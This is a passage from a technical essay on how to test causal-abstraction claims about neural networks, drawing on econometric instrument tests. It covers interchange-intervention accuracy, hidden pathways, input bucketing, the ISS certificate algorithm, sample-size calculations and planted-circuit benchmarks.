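Both sets of constraints assume that imports have the same effect everywhere, so a defender could reply that effects differ between areas. But two-stage least squares then estimates a weighted average of the local effects, and some weights can be negative. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on effects of $1 and $4, the average is −$0.50, although both effects are positive. Hahn and colleagues show that under the first defense, the weights can all be positive only if the shares of different industries are uncorrelated, which is impossible if the shares add up to one. Differing effects may explain the rejection, but they can also leave the estimate without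 a useful meaning.

### Testing a subset of the instruments

Economists can also look for the instrument responsible. They compute the statistic with all the instruments and again without the one they suspect. If all of them are valid, the drop follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a drop above 3.84 is evidence against that instrument. This works only if the remaining instruments are valid.

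In an earlier example, the estimates based on the scholarship and the nearby college both overstated the effect of schooling by $1, while the estimate based on an offer of correspondence courses was correct. With standard errors of 0.1, Q for the three estimates together was 83.

| Suspect | Is it really valid? | Q without it | Drop in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | no | 50 | 33 |
| Nearby college | no | 80 | 3 |
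| Correspondence courses | yes | 0 | 83 |

The largest drop again points to the only valid instrument. If the researcher knew from other evidence that the courses were valid, the same data would lead to the opposite conclusion. Testing the scholarship and the college separately against the courses gives Q values of 80 and 50, so both fail.

Discarding the swaps that failed carries the same risk. The remaining swaps agree with the claim, but that doesn't show they are the ones to trust. Researchers need an equivalent of the instrument known to be valid. They could, for example, run the same alignment search on a network trained to follow a known formula. If the search finds the right variables there, it is less likely to be the cause of a failure on another network.

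### Abstractions that are only approximately true

A high-level model with only minor errors will eventually fail a strict enough test. If it predicts 99% of swaps correctly, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 random swaps without an error, but only a 0.7% chance of passing 500. Similarly, in economics, the J test can reject a model for a violation too small to matter when the sample is large.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful. They therefore drop the requirement that intervening and then translating gives exactly the same result as translating and then intervening. Instead, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if the distance between the two results is at most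 α for every allowed intervention in every context. A tolerance of zero is the same as the exact definition.

This is a worst-case standard, and Beckers and colleagues also define less strict ones. In theory, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan won't do that, so it makes sense to weight the ways of carrying out an intervention by their likelihood.

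The choice makes a large difference in the logic puzzle. Take the site that holds only o3, and the false claim that it holds the full answer, "(o1 and o2) or o3". Count an error as 1 if the output is wrong and 0 otherwise, with all eight rows of the table equally common:

| How the errors are combined | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst combination of base and source | 100% |
| Worst source, averaged over bases | 75% |
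| Worst value of the claimed variable, averaged over sources with that value and over bases | 25% |
| Average over all bases and sources (100% minus the IIA) | 18.75% |

The worst source is a puzzle with o4 true and o3 false. Its answer is true, but the swap carries over only o3, so the output is wrong whenever o4 is false in the base, which is the case for three quarters of bases. An average over all swaps hides this because such sources are uncommon.

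Researchers who accept an approximate model should therefore choose the type of error and the tolerance before the test. They can then use a confidence interval for IIA to test whether the error exceeds the tolerance, rather than whether it is exactly zero. The tolerance has to be small enough to exclude the rivals. With a tolerance of 20% on the average error, the false claim about the full answer would pass.

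### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran strict and lenient tests on six published circuits, each for a different task. Researchers had built two of the six into networks by hand and discovered the other four in trained networks. There were three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to do better than each other.
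- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the full network.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections from randomly added paths, which presumably do nothing.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
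| Docstring (naming the next variable in a description of code) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | fail | fail | fail |

Every discovered circuit fails the strict standard. The circuits did well on the lenient tests, which compared them with random circuits. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful to the full network than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections.

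Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. So the minimality failures show that the published circuits contained unnecessary parts, a much smaller fault than describing the wrong mechanism. The passes are also limited evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests would miss one.

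Removing the indirect object or greater-than circuit by replacing its activity with activity from a similar sentence did more damage than removing everything. This pattern disappeared when the activity was set to zero instead. A surprising failure may therefore come from the intervention rather than the circuit.

### Swaps that produce unfamiliar states

A swap combines parts of two ordinary states, and the result may be a state that the network never reaches by itself. Suppose the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that some pair of states has this problem for almost any shape except a box aligned with the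 coordinate axes. It also finds that several common methods, including DAS, produce unfamiliar states in practice.

Many of these states are harmless, because the unusual part lies in directions that don't affect later layers. Others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The paper constructs a small network that outputs A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and B otherwise. The third unit is zero for every ordinary input. The intervention adds the average difference between A states and B states to a B state. In one case, this leaves the first two units at zero and raises the third to 0.5. The network then outputs A, as predicted, but only because of the third unit, which it never uses to identify A on ordinary inputs.

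The same unit can also make a prediction fail. In an extended version of the network, a context signal adds to the third unit's activity, and the network gives a third answer, C, when the total is large enough. After the intervention, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is between 0.75 and 1. A signal below 1 would never produce C on its own. We learn little from this failure about how the network normally distinguishes A from B.

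Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give a reason against excusing a failed swap whenever the state it produced looks unusual. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to find exactly which interventions depended on them. They then checked whether distance from ordinary states could identify the interventions that gave the right answer through a planted pathway.

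In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at detecting interventions that used a planted pathway. In all four models, these interventions tended to be closer to ordinary states than those that didn't use one. In a better check, Liu and Chen forced the units in the layers after the swap back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the network's preference for its answer disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

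Their main results concern successful interventions, but a similar check should be useful for failures. If a prediction fails but then holds once later units return to their ordinary range, the swap plausibly caused the failure by pushing those units out of range. Showing only that the units were far from their ordinary range would not be a good reason to dismiss the failure.

Hidden pathways also seem to be rare in some models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes on one grammar task relied on such units when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the subspace that seemed to carry the real signal. The check would have missed pathways that relied only on unusual combinations of values, each within its unit's usual range.

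### Finding the inputs on which a claim holds

The remaining possibility is that the claim is right for some inputs and wrong for others, much as a year of schooling can be worth different amounts to different people. An average cannot reveal this, but the pattern of failures can. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues searched for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. Li and colleagues developed this idea into a way to diagnose and repair a failed interpretation:

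1. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and find an alignment map in the usual way.
2. They try swaps between every pair of inputs in a sample and draw a graph. Each input is a point, and a line connects two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions.
3. They search the graph for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finding the largest such group exactly is impractical, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time. It keeps the largest group, removes it from the graph, and can then look for another.
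4. They train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, either from labeled facts about the input or from features of the network's internal state.

The first example was the site at layer 7, token position 77, of the logic puzzle network, where the claim that the site held the full answer had an IIA of about 78%. If the site holds only o3, every swap between two inputs with the same o4 works, because the answer equals o3 when o4 is false and is always true when o4 is true. When o4 differs, the swap works in both directions only if o3 is true in both inputs. The largest fully connected group in the graph should therefore be the six rows with o4 false, and the two rows with o4 true should form a second group.

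Li and colleagues found this split in the trained network and concluded that the claim was missing a distinction, so they added o4 to the high-level model and searched for it. The graph for o4's partial match in layer 5 split again, and this time o1 was false throughout the main bucket. They concluded that o4 was built from o1 and o2. A separate search found o1 at the layer 5 site and o3 at the original layer 7 site. They had started from a model containing only the answer and recovered all the variables of the and-first model.

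This is an impressive use of failed swaps, but the buckets were easy to interpret because the researchers already knew that o1, o2 and o3 were the relevant facts. In a task where nobody knows the relevant facts, a bucket is a list of inputs that somebody still has to explain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a specified task and a candidate interpretation to start from, and that they mostly tested claims about single variables.

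In the second example, a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered who filled a particular container. The claim was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs in the graph were connected. The main bucket mostly contained questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the middle of the list fell outside it. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness by examining each position by hand.

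A simple rule that admitted only those four positions gave an IIA of 90% on new inputs. A classifier that used the network's internal features reached 98%, but the simple rule is easier to understand and check because anyone can apply it without looking inside the network.

The third example was the subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, where swaps worked within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups but mostly failed between them. Only about 10% of the pairs in the graph were connected, and the search found the two groups as separate buckets. Their high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on the network would also pass. The buckets help diagnose the failure, but they don't show that the subspace represents language correctly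 for English or Spanish.

### Combining partial models

If different inputs call for different descriptions, a researcher can assign a high-level model to each group of inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, swaps worked for each number separately, and by layer 11 they worked only for the complete sum. In the layers between, models such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third" were partly accurate. The network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

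A combined model uses one high-level model for some inputs and another for the rest. It can also assign inputs to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the answer. The trivial model had a perfect IIA in every layer, but it doesn't describe how the network gets the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the IIA and the strength of the hypothesis, which is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. A researcher can always raise the IIA by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, but this lowers the reported strength.

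The search sets a minimum IIA and then assigns as many inputs as possible to the informative models. In a second task, on logical formulas with 64 possible inputs, one combination of two models covered 88% of the inputs with an IIA of 100%, while neither model alone covered half. When the minimum was lowered to 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

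### Restricting the inputs after a failure

Removing the inputs on which a claim fails will always raise its IIA, so a high score on the remaining inputs is not by itself evidence for the claim. Even a worthless claim can score well by luck. If a coin flip decides whether each pair of inputs is connected, 1,000 inputs will contain about 17 groups of 15 in which every pair is connected. A researcher who reported only one of these groups would have a perfect score.

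A fresh sample exposes this kind of luck. The researcher finds the group in one sample, writes down a rule for membership, and applies the rule to inputs not used in the search. In the coin-flip example, only about half of the new pairs would be connected. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained serve this purpose, and the rule about positions in the list did fairly well. The size of the group also matters, because chance could not plausibly produce a group containing three quarters of a large sample, like the one in the logic puzzle.

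When the search uses all of a task's 64 or 1,000 possible inputs, as in the experiments on combined models, none are left for a fresh test. The best protection is then to require a short rule that makes sense independently of the test results, such as "questions about the first three statements or the last one". A list of 56 formulas on which the swaps happened to work would not qualify.

Testing on a fresh sample cannot reveal that a restriction has made a claim easy to satisfy. In the logic puzzle, the claim that the layer 7 site holds the full answer has an IIA of 100% on inputs with o4 false, and it would keep that score on any number of new ones. But the full answer and o3 are always the same on those inputs. All 12 pairs of rows that separate this claim from the claim that the site holds o3 combine an input from one bucket with an input from the other, so the restriction removes them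 all. The same thing happens whenever a researcher keeps only inputs whose swaps all agree with a claim. If a rival claim is the true description, this filtering removes the failed pairs that would have shown it.

After restricting the inputs, the researcher should therefore recount the separating pairs and the swaps that should change the output. If either count has fallen to zero, the high score is no reason to prefer the claim. It is usually better to treat the boundary between the buckets as a clue, as Li and colleagues did with the logic puzzle. They used it to revise the high-level model, and the revised model again made predictions about all the inputs, including those on which the original claim had failed.

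## Choosing interventions and measuring the power of the test

Random pairs of inputs are the easiest choice for interchange interventions, but rival interpretations predict the same result for many of them. In the logic puzzle, the claim that a site holds o4 and the claim that it holds p predict different results for only 20 of the 64 pairs. A researcher with particular rivals in mind can work out in advance where their predictions differ and run those swaps first.

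### Swaps on which the rivals disagree

Suppose there are four claims about a site: it holds o4, it holds p, it holds only o3, or it holds the full answer. Two swaps are enough to choose among them, both using a source in which only o1 is true (TFF).

| Base | Prediction if the site holds o4 | If it holds p | If it holds only o3 | If it holds the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | false | true | true | false |
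| FTT | true | true | false | false |

Each claim predicts a different pair of answers, so the network's two answers rule out all but one claim. A single swap would not be enough, because a true-or-false answer can only divide the claims into two groups. In general, separating C claims takes at least log₂ C such swaps in the worst case, however the researcher chooses them.

### Testing until the candidates agree

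Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm called interventional separation selection (ISS). The researcher supplies a set of candidate models, a set of allowed interventions, and a limit R on the cost of each intervention. The cost measures how far an intervention departs from the input that the researcher observed. The algorithm then works as follows:

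1. Keep the candidates that fit the network's behavior on ordinary inputs.
2. Find an allowed intervention, with a cost of at most R, for which two of the remaining candidates predict different answers. By default, choose the cheapest.
3. Run it on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no allowed intervention within the limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

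If any candidates remain, the algorithm issues a certificate that each of them correctly predicts the network's answer to every allowed intervention within the limit, including those that nobody ran. To prove this, suppose one of the candidates is the true model. It never makes a wrong prediction, so step 3 never removes it. When the algorithm stops, all the remaining candidates make the same predictions, and the true model is one of them, so those predictions are right.

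The guarantee is exact rather than probabilistic, but it depends on one of the initial candidates being true. If the algorithm discards every candidate, none of them was true. But the algorithm can also stop with several false candidates that agree with each other, and then it issues a worthless certificate.

Even a valid certificate can leave more than one candidate model. These candidates may differ on interventions that exceed the limit R, or in internal details that never affect the output. The search can also be slow, since deciding whether a separating intervention exists within the limit is NP-complete. The search becomes manageable if each intervention changes only a few variables.

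### An audit of 18 networks that read digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks that take three handwritten digits as input: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one, and the network must classify the selected digit as large or small. Each digit also has a color between green and red. In every image the auditor observes, large digits are reddish and small ones are greenish, so a network that uses color gives the same answers as one that uses shape.

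In a simplified version with only pure red and pure green, the network's reading of each digit could depend on its shape, its color, both together, or either one. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates, and telling them apart takes at least six true-or-false answers in the worst case. ISS never needed more than six edited images to certify all edits that change up to two variables.

The main experiment used continuous colors, so there were infinitely many candidates. Two predictions counted as the same if their probabilities differed by at most 0.05. Recoloring a digit counted as a change equal to the difference in color, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing it with a digit of the other size counted as a change of 1. The audit covered 18 networks, with ten observed images for each.

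| Networks | Number | Average interventions per image, image edits only, R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images where color always matches size | 3 | 7.6 |
| Trained on images where color follows size 90% of the time and is otherwise random | 3 | 13.4 |
| The same, but color follows size 50% of the time | 3 | 21.1 |
| Trained to read a known mixture of shape and color | 6 | 13.0 |
| Bypass networks, which no candidate describes correctly | 3 | 7.9 |

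The average for the first 15 networks is 13.6 interventions per image, with a total cost of 4.0. Random choice among the separating interventions had a cost of 5.3, and random choice among all allowed interventions, with the same stopping rule, had a cost of 33.9.

The networks were small enough for Khanzadeh and colleagues to check each certificate by running every intervention it covered. The candidates included the truth for 96% of the images from these 15 networks. On those images, none of the certificates from 1,728 runs was wrong, while 12% of the certificates on the remaining images were wrong.

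Ordinary accuracy did not show which networks read color. The three networks trained on perfectly matched colors got every held-out image right, but the intended model, which reads shape, mispredicted 32% of their responses to interventions costing up to 1. More images of the same kind would not have helped, because color and shape agree in all of them.

The result is encouraging, but the networks were unusually easy to audit. Each had a single unit for its reading of each digit, so the alignment map was known from the start. In a language model, a researcher would first have to learn the map, and the certificate doesn't account for a map that is wrong or too flexible.

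### An error that every candidate shares

The three bypass networks also have a unit that encodes information about the pointer, but they don't use it. In each network, a second part processes the pointer image separately and selects the digit. Under every candidate, the unit makes this selection.

When the auditor could only edit images, all the certificates were correct. The unit and the bypass both read the pointer's color, so the candidates could describe how the network responds to image edits even though they got its internal structure wrong. When the auditor could also set the unit's value directly, no candidate was true, but ISS still issued void certificates in 37% of runs at R = 0.5 and in 97% at R = 1.

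The algorithm missed the problem because it runs only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and all the candidates gave the unit the same role. In the simplified version, it sometimes even set the unit to test another digit. The answer didn't change because the network doesn't use the unit, but the algorithm treated this as evidence about the other digit.

Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend a validation phase, in which the auditor runs some allowed interventions at random and compares the results with the predictions that the surviving candidates share. At R = 1, twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the void certificates. Choosing interventions at random from the beginning refuted every candidate in 97% of runs, but it is much less efficient when the candidates include the truth. On the other 15 networks, with the same limit and the same kinds of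 intervention, random choice had an average cost of 969, compared with 20 for ISS.

The same thing can happen in the logic puzzle. Suppose the network doesn't use the site. Then the two swaps chosen above don't change its answers to the bases, which are both "true". The claim about p predicts these same answers, so the researcher would conclude that an unused site holds p. Swapping the source TTT into the base FTF would reveal the mistake, because all four claims predict "true" and the network would answer "false". A method that chooses only swaps for which the claims' predictions differ never runs this one.

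Random swaps would probably reveal the error. The claim about p predicts a changed answer for 16 of the 64 pairs, so each random swap has a 25% chance of contradicting it, and ten swaps have a 94% chance of contradicting it at least once.

Researchers can also test a known shared assumption directly. All four claims imply that the network uses the site, so the test should include swaps for which they all predict a change. The first-stage check counts these swaps. For a bypass network, flipping the pointer's unit when the left and right digits differ in size would be enough. But people often don't notice an assumption that all their hypotheses share. Random swaps give some protection if the list of hypotheses is wrong, although separating swaps are more efficient for choosing from that list.

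### How many random swaps to run

If a claim makes a wrong prediction on a share f of all swaps, the probability that it predicts n random swaps correctly is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 5%, this falls below 5% at n = 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. So about 60 random swaps give a 95% chance of detecting a claim that is wrong on 5% of all swaps.

| Share of swaps on which the claim fails | Random swaps needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
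|---|---|
| 31% (the site holds p, but the claim is o4) | 8 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Khanzadeh and colleagues give a similar formula for the number of interventions needed for validation, ln(1/β)/f, where β is the accepted chance of missing the error. It also gives about 60 for f = 5% and β = 5%. With twenty interventions, they missed 31% of the void certificates. If all the void certificates had the same error rate, that rate would be about 6%, and sixty interventions would have caught 97% of them. The real figure would probably be lower, because some certificates likely have rarer errors than others.

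A model that fails on only 1% of swaps has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 swaps. A researcher who considers 1% acceptable and 5% unacceptable can run 181 swaps and allow up to four failures. This test rejects the 5% model about 95% of the time and the 1% model about 4% of the time.

Measuring IIA precisely takes many more swaps than finding a failure. Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average when every score lies between 0 and 1. To estimate the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

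n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an estimate of the IIA within one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 swaps. This number is cautious because the inequality holds however much the scores vary. If the IIA is around 95%, most scores are the same, and the usual normal approximation gives only about 1,800 swaps.

Both calculations assume that the researcher chose the claim before seeing the results. If a researcher tests 100 candidate sites and reports the best one, its score is probably partly luck. A simple correction divides δ by 100, which raises the Hoeffding requirement from 18,400 to about 41,500. Testing the chosen site on fresh swaps often takes less computation.

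### Intervals that stay valid under repeated checking

Researchers also tend to check the results while an experiment is running. They might look after 100 swaps, then after 500, and stop when the score looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for these repeated checks, each of which adds another chance of being misled.

Asiaee first requires the researcher to declare two distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. Fidelity is the average score over both. The method then gives an interval after every swap, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true fidelity, so the researcher can stop at any time and for any reason. The simplest version spreads the 5% chance of error over all possible sample sizes. The interval after n swaps gets a share of 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 1.

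A second version uses an imaginary bettor to produce narrower intervals. For each possible value of the fidelity, the bettor starts with $1 and bets that the scores will not average that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every value against which the bettor has not yet reached $20. It shrinks quickly when the scores vary little.

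The method also lets researchers sample more of the swaps that seem likely to fail. This would normally distort the average, so they weight each score by the swap's probability under the declared distribution divided by its actual probability of selection.

In the logic puzzle, suppose the site holds p but the claim is that it holds o4, and the declared distribution gives all 64 pairs equal probability. The researcher draws half of the sample from that distribution and half from the 20 separating pairs alone. About 66% of the swaps then fail, instead of the 31% expected from the declared distribution alone. Each separating pair now has a 3.28% chance of selection instead of 1.56%, so it gets a weight of 0.476. Multiplying 66% by 0.476 gives an estimated failure rate of 31% under the declared distribution, the same as before.

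Sampling that learned from earlier failures didn't save swaps in Asiaee's comparison. To show that a poor model's fidelity was below 70%, it needed a median of 118 swaps, while plain random sampling needed 88. To show that a better model's fidelity was at least 90%, it needed a median of 3,800, while random sampling needed 1,217. Each median comes from only five runs. The poor model also failed on almost half of its swaps, so there was little need to search for failures. Targeted sampling might be more useful when failures are rare.

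### One network with a fidelity of 99% or 69%

Asiaee's main experiments show how much the declared distribution matters. They used several methods to simplify a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 units in its second hidden layer. A swap exchanged each retained unit between two images with a fixed probability. The table gives the estimated fidelity of the simplified versions that kept 256 units.

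| How the method simplified the network | Each unit swapped with probability 10% | Each unit swapped with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the units that varied least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merged units by a linear rule | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removed units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild swaps, the betting method needed 64 runs to establish that the first version had a fidelity of at least 90%, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. With heavy swaps, no simplified version reached 90%. Both results are correct because they measure the same simplified network's fidelity under different swaps.

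The second experiment tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The researcher ran the model on an altered sentence, replaced the activity of certain attention heads with their activity on the original sentence, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Restoring all 13 heads of a proposed circuit recovered 97.2% of the preference, and restoring only 3 of them recovered 96.4%. The betting method established a recovery of at least 90% after 102 runs for the 13-head circuit and 110 runs for the 3-head circuit. Because both circuits passed this threshold, passing it doesn't show which one better describes what the model normally uses.

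Asiaee acknowledges this limit and distinguishes estimating an average from determining whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure. An interval covers only the sampling error in the average over the declared distribution, not the possibility that this distribution contains no separating pairs. If a site holds p and the declared swaps never separate p from o4, running a million of them would only narrow the interval around 100% fidelity for the false claim that the site holds o4.

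A useful declaration would therefore include the first-stage counts of separating pairs. If only 1% of the pairs separate the claim from a rival, an interval one percentage point wide cannot distinguish the two, even with very good data.

### Planting false hypotheses in known networks

Calculations like these give the power of a test only if we know how often a false claim fails. To measure that rate, researchers need networks whose algorithms they know. *InterpBench* (2024) defines a valid testing protocol as one that distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice, but notes that nobody knows the true circuits of the models people most want to understand.

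One solution is to write the algorithm first. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Since the program is known, a researcher can propose a false description of it and see whether a test rejects that description. However, compiled weights look very different from trained weights, so a test that works well on a compiled network may work badly on a trained one.

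The other solution is to train a network to follow a chosen high-level model, using, for example, the method Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. If that method's loss over all swaps reaches zero, the high-level model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. *InterpBench* uses networks trained with a related method and reports that their weights and activations resemble those of ordinarily trained networks.

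Training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, so the researcher has to check that the network follows the planted model. In the simplified digit task, Khanzadeh and colleagues found that their networks matched the planted descriptions on 98% of images. On the rest, ISS correctly identified what the network did, which differed from the planted description. A researcher who assumed that the network always followed the planted description would have counted those results as errors of the test.

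With known networks available, a power study is similar to the simulations that econometricians use to evaluate the Sargan test:

1. Choose several kinds of error, such as naming the wrong variable, choosing the wrong site, or leaving out a second path to the output.
2. Plant many false claims of each kind.
3. Run the whole procedure on each claim, including the search for an alignment map.
4. Count how many false claims pass. The power is the share that fail.
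5. Do the same for true claims. The share that fail is the size of the test.

The third step is important because searching for a map can make a false claim look better, so testing a false claim with a fixed map would overstate the power of a procedure that normally fits one. Reporting power separately for each kind of error is also useful, because a test might catch nearly all wrong variables but hardly any missing paths.

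The number of planted false claims limits how tightly the study can bound the test's miss rate. If a test rejects all of 100 independent false claims, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of missing such claims is below about 3%. This bound applies only to errors like the planted ones.

### What has been measured so far

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They collected ten systems with known high-level descriptions, including a simulated gas, an electronic circuit, an old computer chip and a transformer compiled with Tracr. They wrote deliberately wrong descriptions of these systems and tested whether each of more than thirty measures could distinguish them from the correct ones.

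In six further experiments, they planted errors that are invisible in ordinary behavior or appear only under particular interventions. IIA distinguished the wrong description from the right one in only two of the six, while their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), did so in all six. CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it intervenes on several variables at once. It also adds random noise to the parts of the system that the high-level model leaves out, to check that they don't matter. Without the added noise, CAE succeeded in four of the six.

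The result is a strong reason not to rely on IIA alone, but it does not show that IIA misses two thirds of false claims in general, because there were only six experiments and Méloux and colleagues designed them to expose subtle errors. The noise test could reject a true claim about a neural network if the noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on its own.

They also tested how many interventions each measure needs. For most systems, power came close to 100% within 30 interventions. However, each comparison used 100 scores for the correct description and 100 for the wrong one. A researcher studying a single network has one claim, no correct description to compare it with, and usually one score, so 30 interventions would give much weaker evidence.

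The compiled transformer, which ranked the tokens in a sequence by size, shows more clearly how the required number of interventions grows. The false description was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, in which case it gave that token the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a sequence of ℓ tokens, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. The number of interventions needed for 95% power grew in proportion to ℓ, as expected for an error of that frequency. The size of the transformer made no noticeable difference. This is encouraging for testing large models, provided that the researcher samples from a distribution in which the error occurs.

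In all these experiments, Méloux and colleagues supplied the alignment map. They warn that CAE doesn't protect against a map made complicated enough to pass. Sutter and colleagues did search for the map in their experiment on two equivalent formulas, but they tested only two small networks and one false claim for each.

| Study | What it measured | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Detection of planted errors in ten systems and six controlled experiments | Maps fitted to the false claim |
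| Khanzadeh and colleagues | Detection of void certificates by random interventions in three bypass networks | Variables spread over many units |
| Sutter and colleagues | IIA of false claims after fitting a map | More than one small task |

None of these studies reports how often a false claim about a language model passes after a full search over sites, subspace sizes and directions, although a reader of a typical interpretability paper would want to know this. There also seem to be no published figures for how this rate changes with the number of swaps, or when joint swaps are used instead of single ones. Random-network baselines don't provide these figures.

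### Stating the assumptions

Until such figures exist, readers have to judge an interpretation partly by its assumptions, which papers often leave out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, activation patching and probing. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the causal claim. None of the papers had a section on them, six discussed some of them, and four stated none. Five papers treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without separately stating why the score would justify it, and three others did so in part.

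A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section wouldn't be expected. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and say the counts are not estimates for the whole field. The first audit still shows that prominent papers can omit such a section.

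They propose that a paper with a causal claim should do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that is supposed to establish it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them
- test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it
- explain what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed

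For the claim that a site holds o4, the researcher might list three assumptions: that a linear map is appropriate, that the swap doesn't activate an unused path, and that the tested pairs separate o4 from p and from an unused site. The researcher can check the third by counting pairs. The first two need experiments, such as fitting the same kind of map to a false claim and checking whether later units stay within their ordinary range. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they want to estimate, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses their evidence cannot tell apart.

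Lin and Liu follow economics, where papers normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. They recognize that sections stating these assumptions could become boilerplate, and economics gives some reason for concern. Its papers have long stated that their instruments must be valid, yet many still present a passed overidentification test as evidence that they are. A list of assumptions is more useful alongside a number that could show the test is weak, such as the share of planted false claims that passed it.
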